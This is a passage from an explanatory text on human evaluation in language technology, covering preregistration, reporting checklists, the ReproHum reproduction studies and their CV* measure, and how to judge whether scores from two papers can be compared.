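The record separates predictions from patterns that the researchers noticed later. Suppose the researchers in the invented study expected A to cover more of each article's main points, but A turned out to be better only at grammar. Without a record, they could write the paper as if grammar had been the main question. A record lets readers see that the grammar result was unexpected and needs a further test. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call testing a stated prediction confirmatory research and searching for patterns exploratory research. Both are useful, but the same result is stronger evidence when the researchers predicted it.

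Preregistration was rare in language technology in 2021. A search of the ACL's online archive reported that year found only four papers that mentioned it, two of which shared a preregistration of their own.

Belz and Thomson recommend completing HEDS after the design is final and before the experiment begins, and including it in the preregistration. The design should not change after that. Authors can still update the form, for instance if an evaluator drops out, and they must later add results such as the agreement score.

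HEDS is not enough on its own, because it has no question about the hypothesis. An author could attach it to the AsPredicted form, which does have one, and write something like this there:

> We expect A to score higher than B on coverage of main points. This is our main comparison. We will also compare grammaticality, but we make no prediction about it.

In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan before the study takes place, and the journal agrees to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can also catch a badly worded question while there is still time to change it. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in the field that offered registered reports.

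### Whether forms improve reporting

The best evidence comes from the Responsible NLP Checklist, which ACL conferences adopted around 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards, using their score for the share of applicable details that a paper reports. Their method, an interrupted time series, compares the trend before an event with the trend after it:

score = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × after + *d* × (year × after)

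Here "after" is 0 for papers from 2018 to 2021 and 1 for papers from 2022 to 2025. *b* is the yearly rise in the score before the checklist, and *d* is the change in that rise afterwards. The model also allows the score to jump in 2022. If the checklist had worked quickly, the score should have jumped clearly in 2022, risen faster afterwards, or both.

The scores were already rising steadily before 2022. They increased modestly that year and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

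This does not show that the checklist failed, for several reasons:

- The dates are blurred. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) introduced the checklist for submissions from December 2021, but conferences adopted the review system at different times. As NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* explains, the checklist was also largely based on one from NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference. Authors who had seen that one may have started to report more before 2022, which would make the earlier trend steeper and the later one look flat by comparison.
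- Nobody knows what would have happened without the checklist. The comparison assumes that a four-year rise would have continued in a straight line. But the easiest improvements may have come first, and the score cannot rise above 1.
- There was no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist, so the analysis cannot separate its effect from other changes in the field.

The rise may have slowed partly because evaluations of model output, which tend to have poorer reporting, became more common after 2022. This shift cannot fully explain the slowdown, because scores levelled off at about the same time for both these evaluations and dataset creation.

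The results by conference are also ambiguous. ACL and NAACL papers at first scored lower than EMNLP papers but later caught up. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform, but the gap had begun to close before 2022.

The overall score also includes many details that the checklist does not cover. Their figures for individual details allow a rough comparison:

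| Detail | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | On the current checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines that readers can obtain | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| Specific rate of pay | 18% | 32% | Yes |
| Evaluators' gender | 1% | 8% | Yes |
| Evaluators' country of residence | 12% | 15% | Yes |
| Total number of evaluators | 49% | 68% | No |
| Training | 13% | 21% | No |
| Number of evaluators per item | 69% | 63% | No |
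| Removal of poor responses | 28% | 24% | No |

The checklist may have helped double the share of tasks with available guidelines, but the share reporting the total number of evaluators rose almost as much, and the checklist has no question about that. Both increases also include any improvement that was already under way. The removal of poor responses fell, perhaps because crowdsourcing dropped from 47% of tasks to 25% and researchers probably screen out fewer responses from people they know.

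A checklist can also have little effect if nobody checks the answers. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete these forms themselves and that reviewers rarely audit them. ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper without review, but only if someone notices that the answers are misleading or that the authors systematically fail to justify them.

Publishing the checklist answers could help. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now appear with their completed checklists. The practice began too late for the time-series analysis to show much about its effect.

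A published checklist can still be incomplete. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2026) left 17 of the 18 questions blank in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their survey of language technology for social good. Most of the questions may not apply to a survey, but the form has a "not applicable" option, and one of the questions left blank, on potential risks, is mandatory for every paper. This one example doesn't show how common blank answers are.

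There seems to be no comparable study of HEDS. Researchers have used it mainly in reproduction studies, where the organisers required it, so its effect on ordinary papers is unknown.

### The cost of completing a form

People who used the first version of HEDS told Shimorina and Belz that it was mostly straightforward but still added considerable work. They had particular trouble with the questions on statistical power and quality criteria. In 2022, Shimorina and Belz were preparing a shorter version that would take about half the effort, but it does not seem to have appeared.

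For a study with two criteria, version 3.0 has 83 questions, up from 63 in version 2.0, which had 29 questions plus 17 for each criterion. The increase adds less work than 20 entirely new questions would, because many of the new questions ask separately for information that authors used to enter in a shared box. Six of the 83 ask only for names, affiliations and email addresses.

Belz and Thomson accept that the form is slow to complete, especially at first. They argue that the effort falls substantially with each use and is far outweighed by the benefit of better science. They may well be right, but they developed the form and do not report how long people took to complete it.

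A bigger obstacle is that authors fill in the form, but other researchers get most of the benefit. Shimorina and Belz expect many authors to avoid the form unless a conference requires it or it becomes normal practice.

Authors gain more if they complete the form before the study, when they can still write any missing instructions for evaluators rather than only report that there were none. In the experience of van Miltenburg and colleagues, preregistration takes little extra effort, particularly when researchers already have to describe the study to an ethics committee.

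How much detail is worth reporting depends on the evaluation's purpose. For a minor check in a paper about something else, a paragraph covering the minimum list and the relevant items among the 20 details is probably enough. Mei and colleagues describe their own coding study in a sample paragraph of about 160 words. A full data sheet is easier to justify if the paper's main claim rests on the ratings or if other researchers will use them to test LLM judges.

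### The invented write-up, completed

The original version had two sentences and gave each system a single score. A version of about 200 words could read as follows:

> We compared systems A and B on 100 news articles, drawn at random from our test set. Three freelance copy-editors, recruited through a professional association, rated both summaries of every article. All were native English speakers, and none knew us or the systems. They gave written consent, completed ten practice items and earned £20 an hour. Our university's ethics committee approved the study. Evaluators saw one summary at a time, in random order, without the system's name. They first counted grammatical errors with the article hidden (5 = none, 1 = five or more). In a separate task, they judged how many of the article's main points the summary included (5 = all, 1 = none). For grammaticality, A scored 4.4 and B 3.7 (difference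 0.7, 95% interval 0.30 to 1.10). For coverage of main points, A scored 3.8 and B 3.9 (difference −0.1, 95% interval −0.50 to 0.30). Krippendorff's alpha, with scores treated as ranks, was 0.61 for grammaticality and 0.42 for coverage. We used a mixed-effects model, as preregistered, and removed no ratings. With only three evaluators, the intervals are probably too narrow. The exact questions and labels are in Appendix B, and all 1,200 ratings are in our repository.

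Averaging the two criteria would still give 4.1 for A and 3.8 for B. But readers can now see that A's lead comes entirely from grammar, and that the study found no clear difference in how well the summaries cover the articles.

The paragraph leaves out some details that another team would need to repeat the study. Readers should be able to interpret the result from the paper alone, so authors can divide the material like this:

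| Place | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Paper | The systems and the source of the items; each criterion and what its scale means; the numbers of evaluators, items and ratings, and who rated what; the evaluators' relevant background, recruitment and pay; scores with intervals and agreement; exclusions; the main limitations |
| Appendix | Full instructions and practice items; exact questions and every label; screenshots; entry requirements and the rule on AI tools; exclusion rules; the power calculation; the full statistical model; the completed data sheet |
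| Data release | The articles and summaries, where copyright allows; one row per rating, with codes for the evaluator, item and system; the analysis code; a working copy of the rating page; a link to the preregistration |

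## What happens when others try to repeat an evaluation

Authors rarely publish enough information for another team to repeat a human evaluation, and when a team does repeat one, the scores often change. Most of the evidence comes from ReproHum, a project in which about 20 laboratories set out to repeat evaluations from recent papers and learn which features, such as having more evaluators, make an evaluation easier to repeat.

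### From 177 papers to six experiments

The organisers searched one leading conference and one journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, report how many papers were left after each step:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
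| Contained a suitable evaluation | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Every recorded detail was clear | 15 |
| Chosen for the first repeats | 5 (six experiments) |

Most of the 61 papers that were excluded at the first step did not report a new evaluation of system outputs. The rest had evaluations that needed specialists such as doctors, followed people over a long period, or would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to evaluators.

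Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers came with enough public information to repeat the evaluation, so the organisers emailed the authors. Even after reminders, the organisers received replies for only 45 papers (39%). For eight of these, the authors then stopped answering. For another 16, the authors could not send the texts or the interface that evaluators had used, most often because they had left the post they held at the time, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files.

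*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) checked the 5% figure on a new random sample of 20 papers and found both the interface and the outputs for just one. This agrees with the larger count, but a sample this small is compatible with rates up to about 25%. Of the 26 experiments described in the 20 papers, the type of evaluator was clear for 14, the definitions shown to evaluators for five, and the instructions for three.

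Help from authors therefore raised the share of usable papers from about 5% to 17%, or to 13% if every detail has to be clear. Some authors who never replied may still have had their files, so the share of evaluations that could in principle be repeated is probably higher, but other teams have no way to get those files.

### Flaws in the experiments

Once the organisers had the materials, they found mistakes in them. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report at least one flaw in each of the six experiments. They do not name the papers, partly because they think such flaws may occur in every researcher's work at some point. These are some of the flaws from the two accounts:

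| Flaw | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators had to type the scores for all of a text's sentences into one cell, with commas between them, and sometimes typed too few | A screenshot |
| The authors kept only the ratings of the evaluator they considered most experienced | The rule for combining ratings |
| The authors excluded people whose answers seemed too far from what they expected | The exclusion rule, or a statement that there was none |
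| A script kept only the last error in each sentence and lost the others | The script and the individual annotations |
| A paper reported 50 items for each of two conditions, when there were 25 | The list of items |
| Evaluators rated very different numbers of texts, although the authors reported equal numbers | The individual ratings |
| A mistake in the randomisation left the items unshuffled | The ratings, with the position of each item |

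A fuller description would have exposed the awkward interface and the exclusions, which the authors knew about, but not the coding errors or the wrong counts, which they were unaware of. Other people can find those mistakes only by checking the files. Thomson and colleagues cite a study of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which found flaws in 44% of the trials that came with data on individual patients and in 2% of those without.

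Dropping ratings without reporting it can make an evaluation look much better than it was. In a seventh experiment, outside the original six, the researchers dropped every rating that was more than one median absolute deviation from the median. Suppose four evaluators rate a sentence's fluency 1, 1, 2 and 0. The median is 1 and the median absolute deviation is 0.5, so the rule removes the 2 and the 0, and the two remaining evaluators agree perfectly. The usual cutoff of three deviations would have kept all four ratings.

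Some of the flaws could not have changed a result. One team published the platform IDs of its crowd workers, which breached their privacy but did not affect the scores. Another team's public code contained a command that would have shown evaluators one system's outputs twice and omitted another's. The team said it introduced this mistake when documenting the code after the experiment. If so, its own result would be sound, but anyone who followed the published code would have run a different experiment. A short automatic test that the outputs in each comparison differ would have caught the mistake.

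### Measuring how close a repeat comes

Two teams will almost never get exactly the same average, so ReproHum measures the distance between the original score and the repeats. It uses a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, gives the formula:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* ÷ |*m*|

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* is their mean, and *s*\* is their corrected standard deviation. A standard deviation from two or three scores tends to be too small, and both the correction and the term in brackets compensate for this. For two scores, the correction divides the ordinary standard deviation by 0.798.

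Suppose the original study reports an average of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the repeat gets 3.7:

1. Subtract 1 from each score so that the scale starts at zero. This gives 3.1 and 2.7, with a mean of 2.9.
2. The standard deviation of 3.1 and 2.7 is 0.283.
3. Dividing by 0.798 gives 0.354.
4. CV* is 100 × 1.125 × 0.354 ÷ 2.9, or about 13.8.

With only two scores, CV* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean, and 0.4 ÷ 2.9 is also 13.8%.

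Without the first step, the mean would be 3.9 and the result 10.2. The shift matters because the number at the bottom of a scale is arbitrary. A team that numbered the same five labels from 0 to 4 would have recorded 3.1 and 2.7 for the same responses, and that numbering should not make its repeat look worse.

The shift does not remove every such effect, because CV* also depends on which end of the scale is zero. In one ReproHum experiment, evaluators ranked two summaries, giving the better one a 1 and the other a 2. A system's average rank was 1.38 in the original and 1.27 and 1.49 in two repeats, which gives a CV* of 35.4. If the better summary had received the 2 instead, the same choices would have given a CV* of 21.7.

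The organisers call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the values from earlier repeats of human evaluations, so a "good" result is close by the standards of the field but may not be close enough for a particular purpose.

Readers who only want to know which system is better can look at the order of the systems instead. Belz compares the orders by counting the pairs of systems that come out in the same order in both evaluations.

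### Results from the ReproNLP shared tasks

The laboratories reported most of their repeats through ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which teams repeat evaluations by a common procedure. Each repeat covers one quality criterion on one dataset. The 2024 round added 19 studies. The 2025 round, described by Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, added eight repeats of six experiments:

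| What evaluators judged | Response | Evaluators in the original | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | Best and worst of four | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | Better of two | Unknown (120 in each repeat) | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
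| Whether restyled sentences keep the meaning | Slider from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | Better of two | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual truth of definitions | Yes or no | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats put all the systems in their original order, whereas none of the earliest repeats, from 2020 to 2022, did so for every criterion. In the 2024 round, two laboratories repeated each of five experiments, with a different pair of laboratories for each experiment. Both repeats put all the systems in their original order for two of the five experiments.

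A repeated evaluation can produce the same ranking with different scores. In the readability experiment, the new evaluators scored all three sources of text between 0.57 and 0.94 points lower, but the order stayed the same. The repeat supported the claim that one system writes more readable questions than another, but not the claim that its questions score 4.7 out of 5.

The organisers expected 2025 to be the last round of the series, and no 2026 round seems to have followed.

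### Whether simpler tasks repeat better

Belz and colleagues list CV* for 26 evaluations from the rounds of 2023 to 2025. They noticed lower values where there were more evaluators and where evaluators had fewer options to choose from. Sorting their list by both features gives the following counts of evaluations with a CV* below 23:

| | Three response options or fewer | More than three |
|---|---|---|
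| Seven or more evaluators | 10 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Six or fewer | 4 of 7 | 0 of 5 |

(The number of evaluators is the original study's, or that of the repeats where the original number is unknown.)

Both features seem to help, but the limit of 23 exaggerates the pattern because that limit comes from the organisers' own description of these results. With a limit of 30, the top of their medium band, the bottom row becomes 5 of 7 and 3 of 5. The evaluations differed in many other ways, so the table can't show that adding evaluators or removing options would have made a particular evaluation more repeatable.

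A question can be hard even when it has few options. The evaluation of factual truth had only "yes" and "no", but evaluators had to decide whether a definition of a scientific term contained an error. It had one of the worst results of the 26. When the repeat counted a definition as wrong if either of its two evaluators found an error, all three systems came out at exactly 78%.

The two highest values, 84.8 and 149.7, come from evaluations where people counted problems (facts that contradicted the data, and redundancies). Counting may be hard to repeat, but the values could also be high partly because CV* divides by the average count. When a problem is rare, that average is close to zero, so a small difference looks large. The evaluators who counted contradicted facts also counted supported ones, and the CV* for those counts was only 11.9.

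### Repeating an evaluation of fact-checking explanations

A 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues tested two systems that explain why a claim is true or false. One learned to write explanations and judge claims at the same time, and the other learned to write explanations separately. Three evaluators ranked the two systems' explanations and a human-written one for coverage, meaning that an explanation leaves out no important point.

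Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated this for 40 claims. They did not contact the original authors themselves. The organisers had already obtained further information from them, and passed on:

- the individual ratings, in which some evaluators had judged about 80 items and others 39, with some answers missing;
- a description of the evaluators, who were colleagues of the authors, had experience of fact-checking tasks, and were not all native speakers of English.

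Loakman and Lin therefore had to decide what a comparable group would be. They chose three PhD students in language technology who had worked on fact-checking or similar tasks. They also removed the other criteria from the instructions and added drop-down menus so that evaluators could not enter an invalid rank.

Another laboratory repeated the same experiment. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, set the average ranks side by side, where 1 is best:

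| Explanation | Original | Loakman and Lin | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.48 | 1.62 | 2.18 |
| System that learned both tasks together | 1.68 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| System that learned to explain separately | 1.89 | 2.05 | 1.93 |

Loakman and Lin got the same ranking as the original study, but in the second laboratory the human explanations fell from first place to last. The system that learned both tasks together still beat the other system in all three evaluations. That comparison was the main point of the original study, so both repeats supported its central claim.

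Even the original averages are uncertain, because both laboratories recalculated them from the individual ratings and got results that matched neither the published figures nor each other. The averages for the first repeat also differ slightly between sources. Loakman and Lin's own paper gives 1.58, 1.83 and 2.03.

Their paper also shows why the shift to zero matters. It reports CV* values between 6.5 and 8.5, which would count as good, but these come from ranks that start at 1. Shifting the ranks to start at 0 gives values between 14.5 and 19.8, which are medium.

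### Repeating an evaluation of a translation error detector

In 2022, Vamvas and Sennrich published a method for finding words that a machine translation has left out or added. It deletes a phrase from the source sentence and checks whether the existing translation becomes more probable. If so, the translation probably left that phrase out. To test the method, two evaluators each looked at about 700 highlighted phrases. They decided whether each phrase was translated correctly, then chose a reason from a list.

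Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated the English-to-German part. The original team had published its data, code and guidelines, far more than most authors do, but the rating interface no longer ran. It was a modified version of a public tool that had since changed, and some of the software it depended on was no longer available. Plátek and colleagues could repeat the evaluation only because the original team had kept a packaged copy of the interface with all the software it needed.

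They also found a bug in the published analysis script. When a sentence had several highlighted phrases, the script kept only the last one. Correcting this added 54 examples to the original data, less than 4% of the total.

The new evaluators were again two students who were native speakers of German. They spoke the German of Germany rather than Switzerland, and one studied public health instead of language technology. These are the shares of highlighted phrases where the evaluators confirmed the error that the method had reported:

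| Error reported by the method | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Added words | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Omitted words | 36.3% | 14.2% |

Plátek and colleagues conclude that their results generally support the original findings, because the method was again more accurate for omissions than for additions. But the method looks less useful in the repeat, which found that only one in seven reported omissions was real, compared with about one in three in the original study.

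Most of this drop comes from a single option on the list of reasons. The original evaluators judged 107 phrases to be wrongly translated because the translation left out trivial information. The new evaluators did so only seven times. They much more often called such a translation correct and gave the missing information as the reason someone might object to it (103 times, against 25 in the original). Both pairs apparently saw similar omissions but disagreed about whether a trivial omission is an error, which a sentence in the guidelines could have settled.

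The two evaluators within each study agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 in the original and 0.60 in the repeat, but the two pairs reached very different results. Agreement within one study is therefore weak evidence that its result will hold with new evaluators.

The paper's CV* values for omissions also need correcting. It gives 19.6 for confirmed omissions and 15.3 for translation errors of any kind, but these are standard deviations that have not been divided by the mean. The formula gives about 87 and 56, which moves both results from medium to poor.

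### Why repeats give different results

Most evaluations are never repeated, mainly because details are missing. Missing details are a less convincing explanation for differences between the repeats that did take place, because the original authors helped those teams. From 2024 on, when a point was still unclear, both laboratories repeating an experiment also used the same agreed solution, so a missing detail cannot easily explain why their results differed.

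In one such pair, four evaluators per study rated summaries of meetings from 1 to 5 for informativeness. The human-written summaries averaged 4.70 in the original study, 4.60 in the first repeat and 2.40 in the second. Across all seven sources of summaries, the original scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the first repeat and 0.01 with those from the second.

When two repeats agree with each other but not with the original, a missing detail is a more plausible explanation. This happened in a comparison of the fluency of different systems' texts. The original evaluators called two texts equally fluent in 33% to 40% of comparisons, compared with 19% to 23% in one repeat and 28% to 32% in the other. The results of the two repeats correlated at 0.75 with each other, but at −0.36 and 0.07 with the original. Perhaps something encouraged the original evaluators to choose ties, and nobody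 recorded it. But the evaluators were crowd workers, so the people available on the platform may also have changed.

Flawed execution is common, but nobody has measured how often it changes a result. Fixing the bug in the translation study changes the figure for omissions only slightly, from 36.3% to 36.6% in the original and from 14.2% to 14.7% in the repeat. Keeping only one favoured evaluator's ratings could matter far more. The repeats may also have flaws, so a disagreement does not show which study went wrong. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists incomplete documentation and errors in running experiments among recurring concerns, but only 24 of the 257 papers it reviewed were about reporting.

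The best-supported explanation for differences between completed repeats is that evaluators differ and most studies use few of them. With only three or four evaluators, the result depends heavily on who they are. This is consistent with the better results from seven or more. Small groups can still succeed, as in one ReproHum experiment where three evaluators were enough for a CV* below 10 on all three criteria.

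Adding more evaluators would not remove every difference between people. A hundred translators trained to report every omission would still disagree with a hundred readers who ignore harmless ones, and each result could be correct for the group that produced it.

Belz and colleagues tried to settle three of the disagreements in the 2025 round by giving the same task to language models. The models ranked the systems in the same order as the original evaluators for factual truth and overall quality, but their results for the restyled sentences fell between the original and the repeat. This is a weak way to settle disagreements between human evaluations, because researchers use human ratings to check whether language models judge text well.

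Repeating the same experiment more times would give better evidence. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, recommend systematic reviews that combine several comparable studies, so that a conclusion does not depend on one sample of people or texts, or on one team's mistakes. They add that the field has almost no such reviews.

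## Deciding whether results from two papers can be compared

A team that repeats an evaluation tries to keep everything the same, but independent teams don't, so readers have to work out what their evaluations had in common. Suppose paper 1 reports a fluency score of 4.2 out of 5 for system D, paper 2 reports 78 out of 100 for system E, and a reader wants to know which system writes more fluently.

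### Why rescaling gives a false answer

Converting both scores to percentages requires accounting for the lowest possible score on each scale. D scored 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it has 3.2 of the 4 available points, or 80%, which puts it 2 points ahead. Simply dividing 4.2 by 5 would give 84% and a lead of 6 points.

That correction deals only with how the scale is numbered. It can't show how the evaluators in paper 2 would have scored D's summaries on their 0-to-100 slider. Suppose they would have scored them like this:

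| D's summaries | Share | Score in paper 1 | Score on paper 2's slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 40% | 5 | 95 |
| One small slip | 40% | 4 | 70 |
| Awkward throughout | 20% | 3 | 40 |
| Average | | 4.2 | 74 |

D would then have scored 74 in paper 2, four points behind E, although rescaling puts D two points ahead. Readers cannot work out the 74 from the two papers.

### A procedure in five steps

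The order of the steps matters, because a mismatch in the criterion makes the rest of the check pointless.

| Step | What to match | Missing detail that blocks the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Criterion | The definition and question, whatever the name | The question that evaluators answered |
| 2. Task | The input, the type and length of output, and the language | The dataset, or an example input and output |
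| 3. Evaluators and instrument | Who gave the ratings, and on what scale | The evaluators' background, or the scale's labels |
| 4. Items and systems | How the team chose the items, and which version of each system it ran | The selection method, or the version |
| 5. Decision | Everything above, plus any systems that appear in both papers | Any of these details |

The first step is to compare the questions that evaluators were asked. Suppose paper 1 prints its question, "How smoothly does this summary read?", while paper 2 reports only that evaluators rated fluency. The reader can't compare the results unless the second team supplies its question. If that question is about grammatical errors, the scores measure different qualities and the reader should not compare them.

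Papers can use the same name for different criteria, or different names for nearly the same one. Belz and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Juraska and colleagues that defines coherence as a conversation's grammaticality and fluency. Chen and colleagues (2020) give nearly the same definition for "language naturalness", while Chai and Wan (2020) use "coherence" for whether a question fits the ones before it. A reader who matched criteria by name would compare Juraska and colleagues' results with Chai and Wan's instead of Chen and colleagues'.

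Suppose the second team replies that it asked, "Does this summary flow well?" The criteria now match. But if D writes two-sentence summaries and E writes 200-word ones, E has far more chances to produce an awkward sentence, so its lower score might be due only to length.

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) points out that direct scores depend on evaluators keeping to a consistent standard. Nothing ensures that two separate groups of evaluators use the same standard. In the experiment by Karpinska and colleagues, ratings of the same stories by crowd workers in different countries differed by 0.66 points.

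The choice of which outputs to evaluate can reverse a study's ranking of models. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had four language models each answer a workplace question 20 times, then kept each model's best and worst answers. GPT-4 had the highest average in direct ratings because its two answers were similar in quality. But the best answer from each of the other models scored higher overall than either of GPT-4's, so a study that kept only the best answers would have ranked GPT-4 last.

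Readers also need to know a system's exact version or the date on which the team generated the outputs, because a company can update a commercial model without renaming it.

**Step 5.** The reader can now decide what to compare:

| What matches | What readers can compare |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the articles | The scores, allowing for the differences that repeats of one evaluation show |
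| Criterion and task, with two or more systems in both papers | The order of the shared systems |
| Criterion and task, with one system in both papers | Whether D and E each beat that system |
| Criterion and task, with no system in both papers | Nothing |
| Criterion different or unknown | Nothing |

Belz lists 22 properties of an experiment, a few of which apply only to automatic metrics. Two evaluations should give the same results if all these properties match, but we should expect different results if some differ. Belz acknowledges that the choice of these 22 has no objective basis yet, because too few experiments have been repeated to show which properties matter.

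In the invented pair, D and E each appear in only one paper, so the papers share no ranking to check. Even if everything matched, the reader could not tell which system is better. The gap between 80 and 78 is about 2.5% of their average, and the ReproHum organisers call a repeat evaluation good if its score is within about 10% of the original.

Most pairs of papers will fail at some step. At the reporting rates Mei and colleagues found, two papers picked at random have about a 27% chance of both including guidelines for evaluators and about an 8% chance of both showing the rating interface.

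### When both papers include the same baseline

Published results are mostly not directly comparable, as Belz notes, so researchers often re-evaluate an existing system alongside their new one. If two papers evaluate the same older system, readers can use it as a reference point.

Suppose the older system scored 3.7 in paper 1 and 70 in paper 2. The reader then knows that D and E both beat it. Comparing each new system with the older one also removes the effect of evaluators' general strictness, which lowers the scores of both systems in a paper equally.

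D's larger lead over the baseline doesn't establish that D is better than E. D's lead is 0.5 points, or 12.5% of its scale, and E's is 8 points, or 8% of its scale. But the steps on the two scales may be unequal, as they were in the table of D's summaries. The baseline may also be weak on the articles in paper 1, which would make any competitor look good. And the two baselines may differ despite having the same name, for example because one team retrained the system or used other settings.

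The leads are uncertain too. In the earlier example with three evaluators and 100 articles, the standard error of a lead was 0.207 points. The standard error of the difference between two such leads is √(0.207² + 0.207²), or 0.293 points. Even if both papers used the same scale, their leads would have to differ by about 0.57 points before a reader could be reasonably confident that one was larger.

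If the first team has released D's summaries, the second team can do better by mixing them with E's summaries of the same articles and having one group of evaluators rate both. The comparison then no longer depends on how closely the two papers' evaluation methods match.

### Whether rankings survive a change of set-up

Some researchers would consider this procedure too strict for comparing rankings. They would argue that a different scale or group of evaluators may shift all the scores but will usually leave the better system ahead. Belz and colleagues expect rankings to agree across most well-designed evaluations that assess the same criterion on the same systems and data.

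The view depends on an assumption, stated in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), that methods of collecting judgements are noisy but do not favour a particular system. If so, the noise cancels out as ratings accumulate, and every method approaches the same ranking of the systems. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the paper checked its rankings against the one that each method gave on all the data.

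*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) had people judge summaries for coherence and repetition, both by rating and by ranking them. The two methods put the systems in compatible orders, although neither separated them well for repetition. Raters agreed little on single summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition. But when the judgements were split into two halves, the systems' average scores in each half correlated at 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition.

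*Error Span Annotation* (2024) tested a way of evaluating machine translation in which evaluators highlight errors and then give a score. Across 78 pairs of systems, the method's rankings matched those from an earlier, more detailed error-marking study about as well as rankings from a new round of detailed marking did. Rankings from evaluators who gave only a score matched less well.

Other results are less encouraging. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) ran the same split-half check on two sets of news summaries:

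| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Choosing the best and worst of a set | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The rating scale gave stable system scores on one dataset but not on the other, so it may work in one study but not in the next. High stability values show only that a method gives similar results when different people use it. To compare two papers, a reader needs to know whether the papers' methods give similar results to each other.

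Popp and colleagues tested that more directly by using four methods to collect judgements of the same eight texts. GPT-4 came first with every method, but the order of the other models varied. They report no correlation between the models' ranks in pairwise choices and in best-and-worst choices, which is hard to reconcile with the overall orders they describe, since these differ only in the two middle places. A different group of five people used each method, so some of the variation may come from differences between the groups. They calculate that comparing the models properly would take between 32 and 382 people, depending on the method.

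The assumption that noise is unbiased is the weakest part of the case. *Error Span Annotation* notes that methods may give different weight to fluency and adequacy. Suppose one translation system writes smooth sentences with occasional mistranslations, and another is accurate but clumsy. A method that draws attention to errors of meaning will rate the second system higher, and collecting more ratings will only make that result more certain. The professional translators and crowd workers in the study by Freitag and colleagues disagreed in much this way about human and machine translations.

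On this evidence, if two papers judged the same criterion, a reader can reasonably expect a system that scores far above another in one paper to score above it in the other too. Systems with close scores may well be ranked in the opposite order. This evidence does not help a reader compare D with E, because no single evaluation included both.

### Pooling results from many papers

Thomson and colleagues recommend systematic reviews, which barely exist in the field. These reviews are especially useful when evaluations are small, because several studies with three evaluators each can together support a conclusion that one such study could not.

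Unclear criteria can make a pooled result wrong as well as imprecise. Suppose twelve papers test whether a new training method improves fluency, each on a five-point scale. In six, evaluators judged grammaticality, which was already near perfect, and the average gain was 0. In the other six, they judged how well the text flowed, and the average gain was 0.4. A reviewer who pools all twelve because they all use the word "fluency" will report a gain of 0.2, which is not the effect on either quality. Mei and colleagues accept that studies with different aims need different evaluations, but warn that the current variety makes findings difficult to combine.

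Repeats of earlier evaluations would be the easiest studies to pool, but few researchers attempt them. Thomson and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in 2024. In the previous five years, 36 of them had tried to recreate a human evaluation, and 26 of those 36 had trouble getting full details of its design. Another 72 had run human evaluations but never recreated one, and 23 of these said one reason was that recreations are hard to publish. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so recreations may be even rarer in the field as a whole.

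A reviewer can avoid averaging results that measure different things by grouping them according to the question evaluators answered and pooling only within each group. The reviewer should also report how many papers they left out because the criterion was unclear, since those may be the majority.

### Checking automatic metrics against people

Researchers usually validate an automatic metric by correlating its scores with human evaluators' scores for the same outputs. Belz and colleagues point out that this assumes both sets of scores measure the same thing.

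Belz and colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether BLEU, a score based on word overlap, correlates consistently with fluency. Many papers conclude that it does not, but the human evaluations behind that conclusion used "fluency" for different qualities. BLEU could correlate well with one of these qualities and badly with another, which would make the results look inconsistent.

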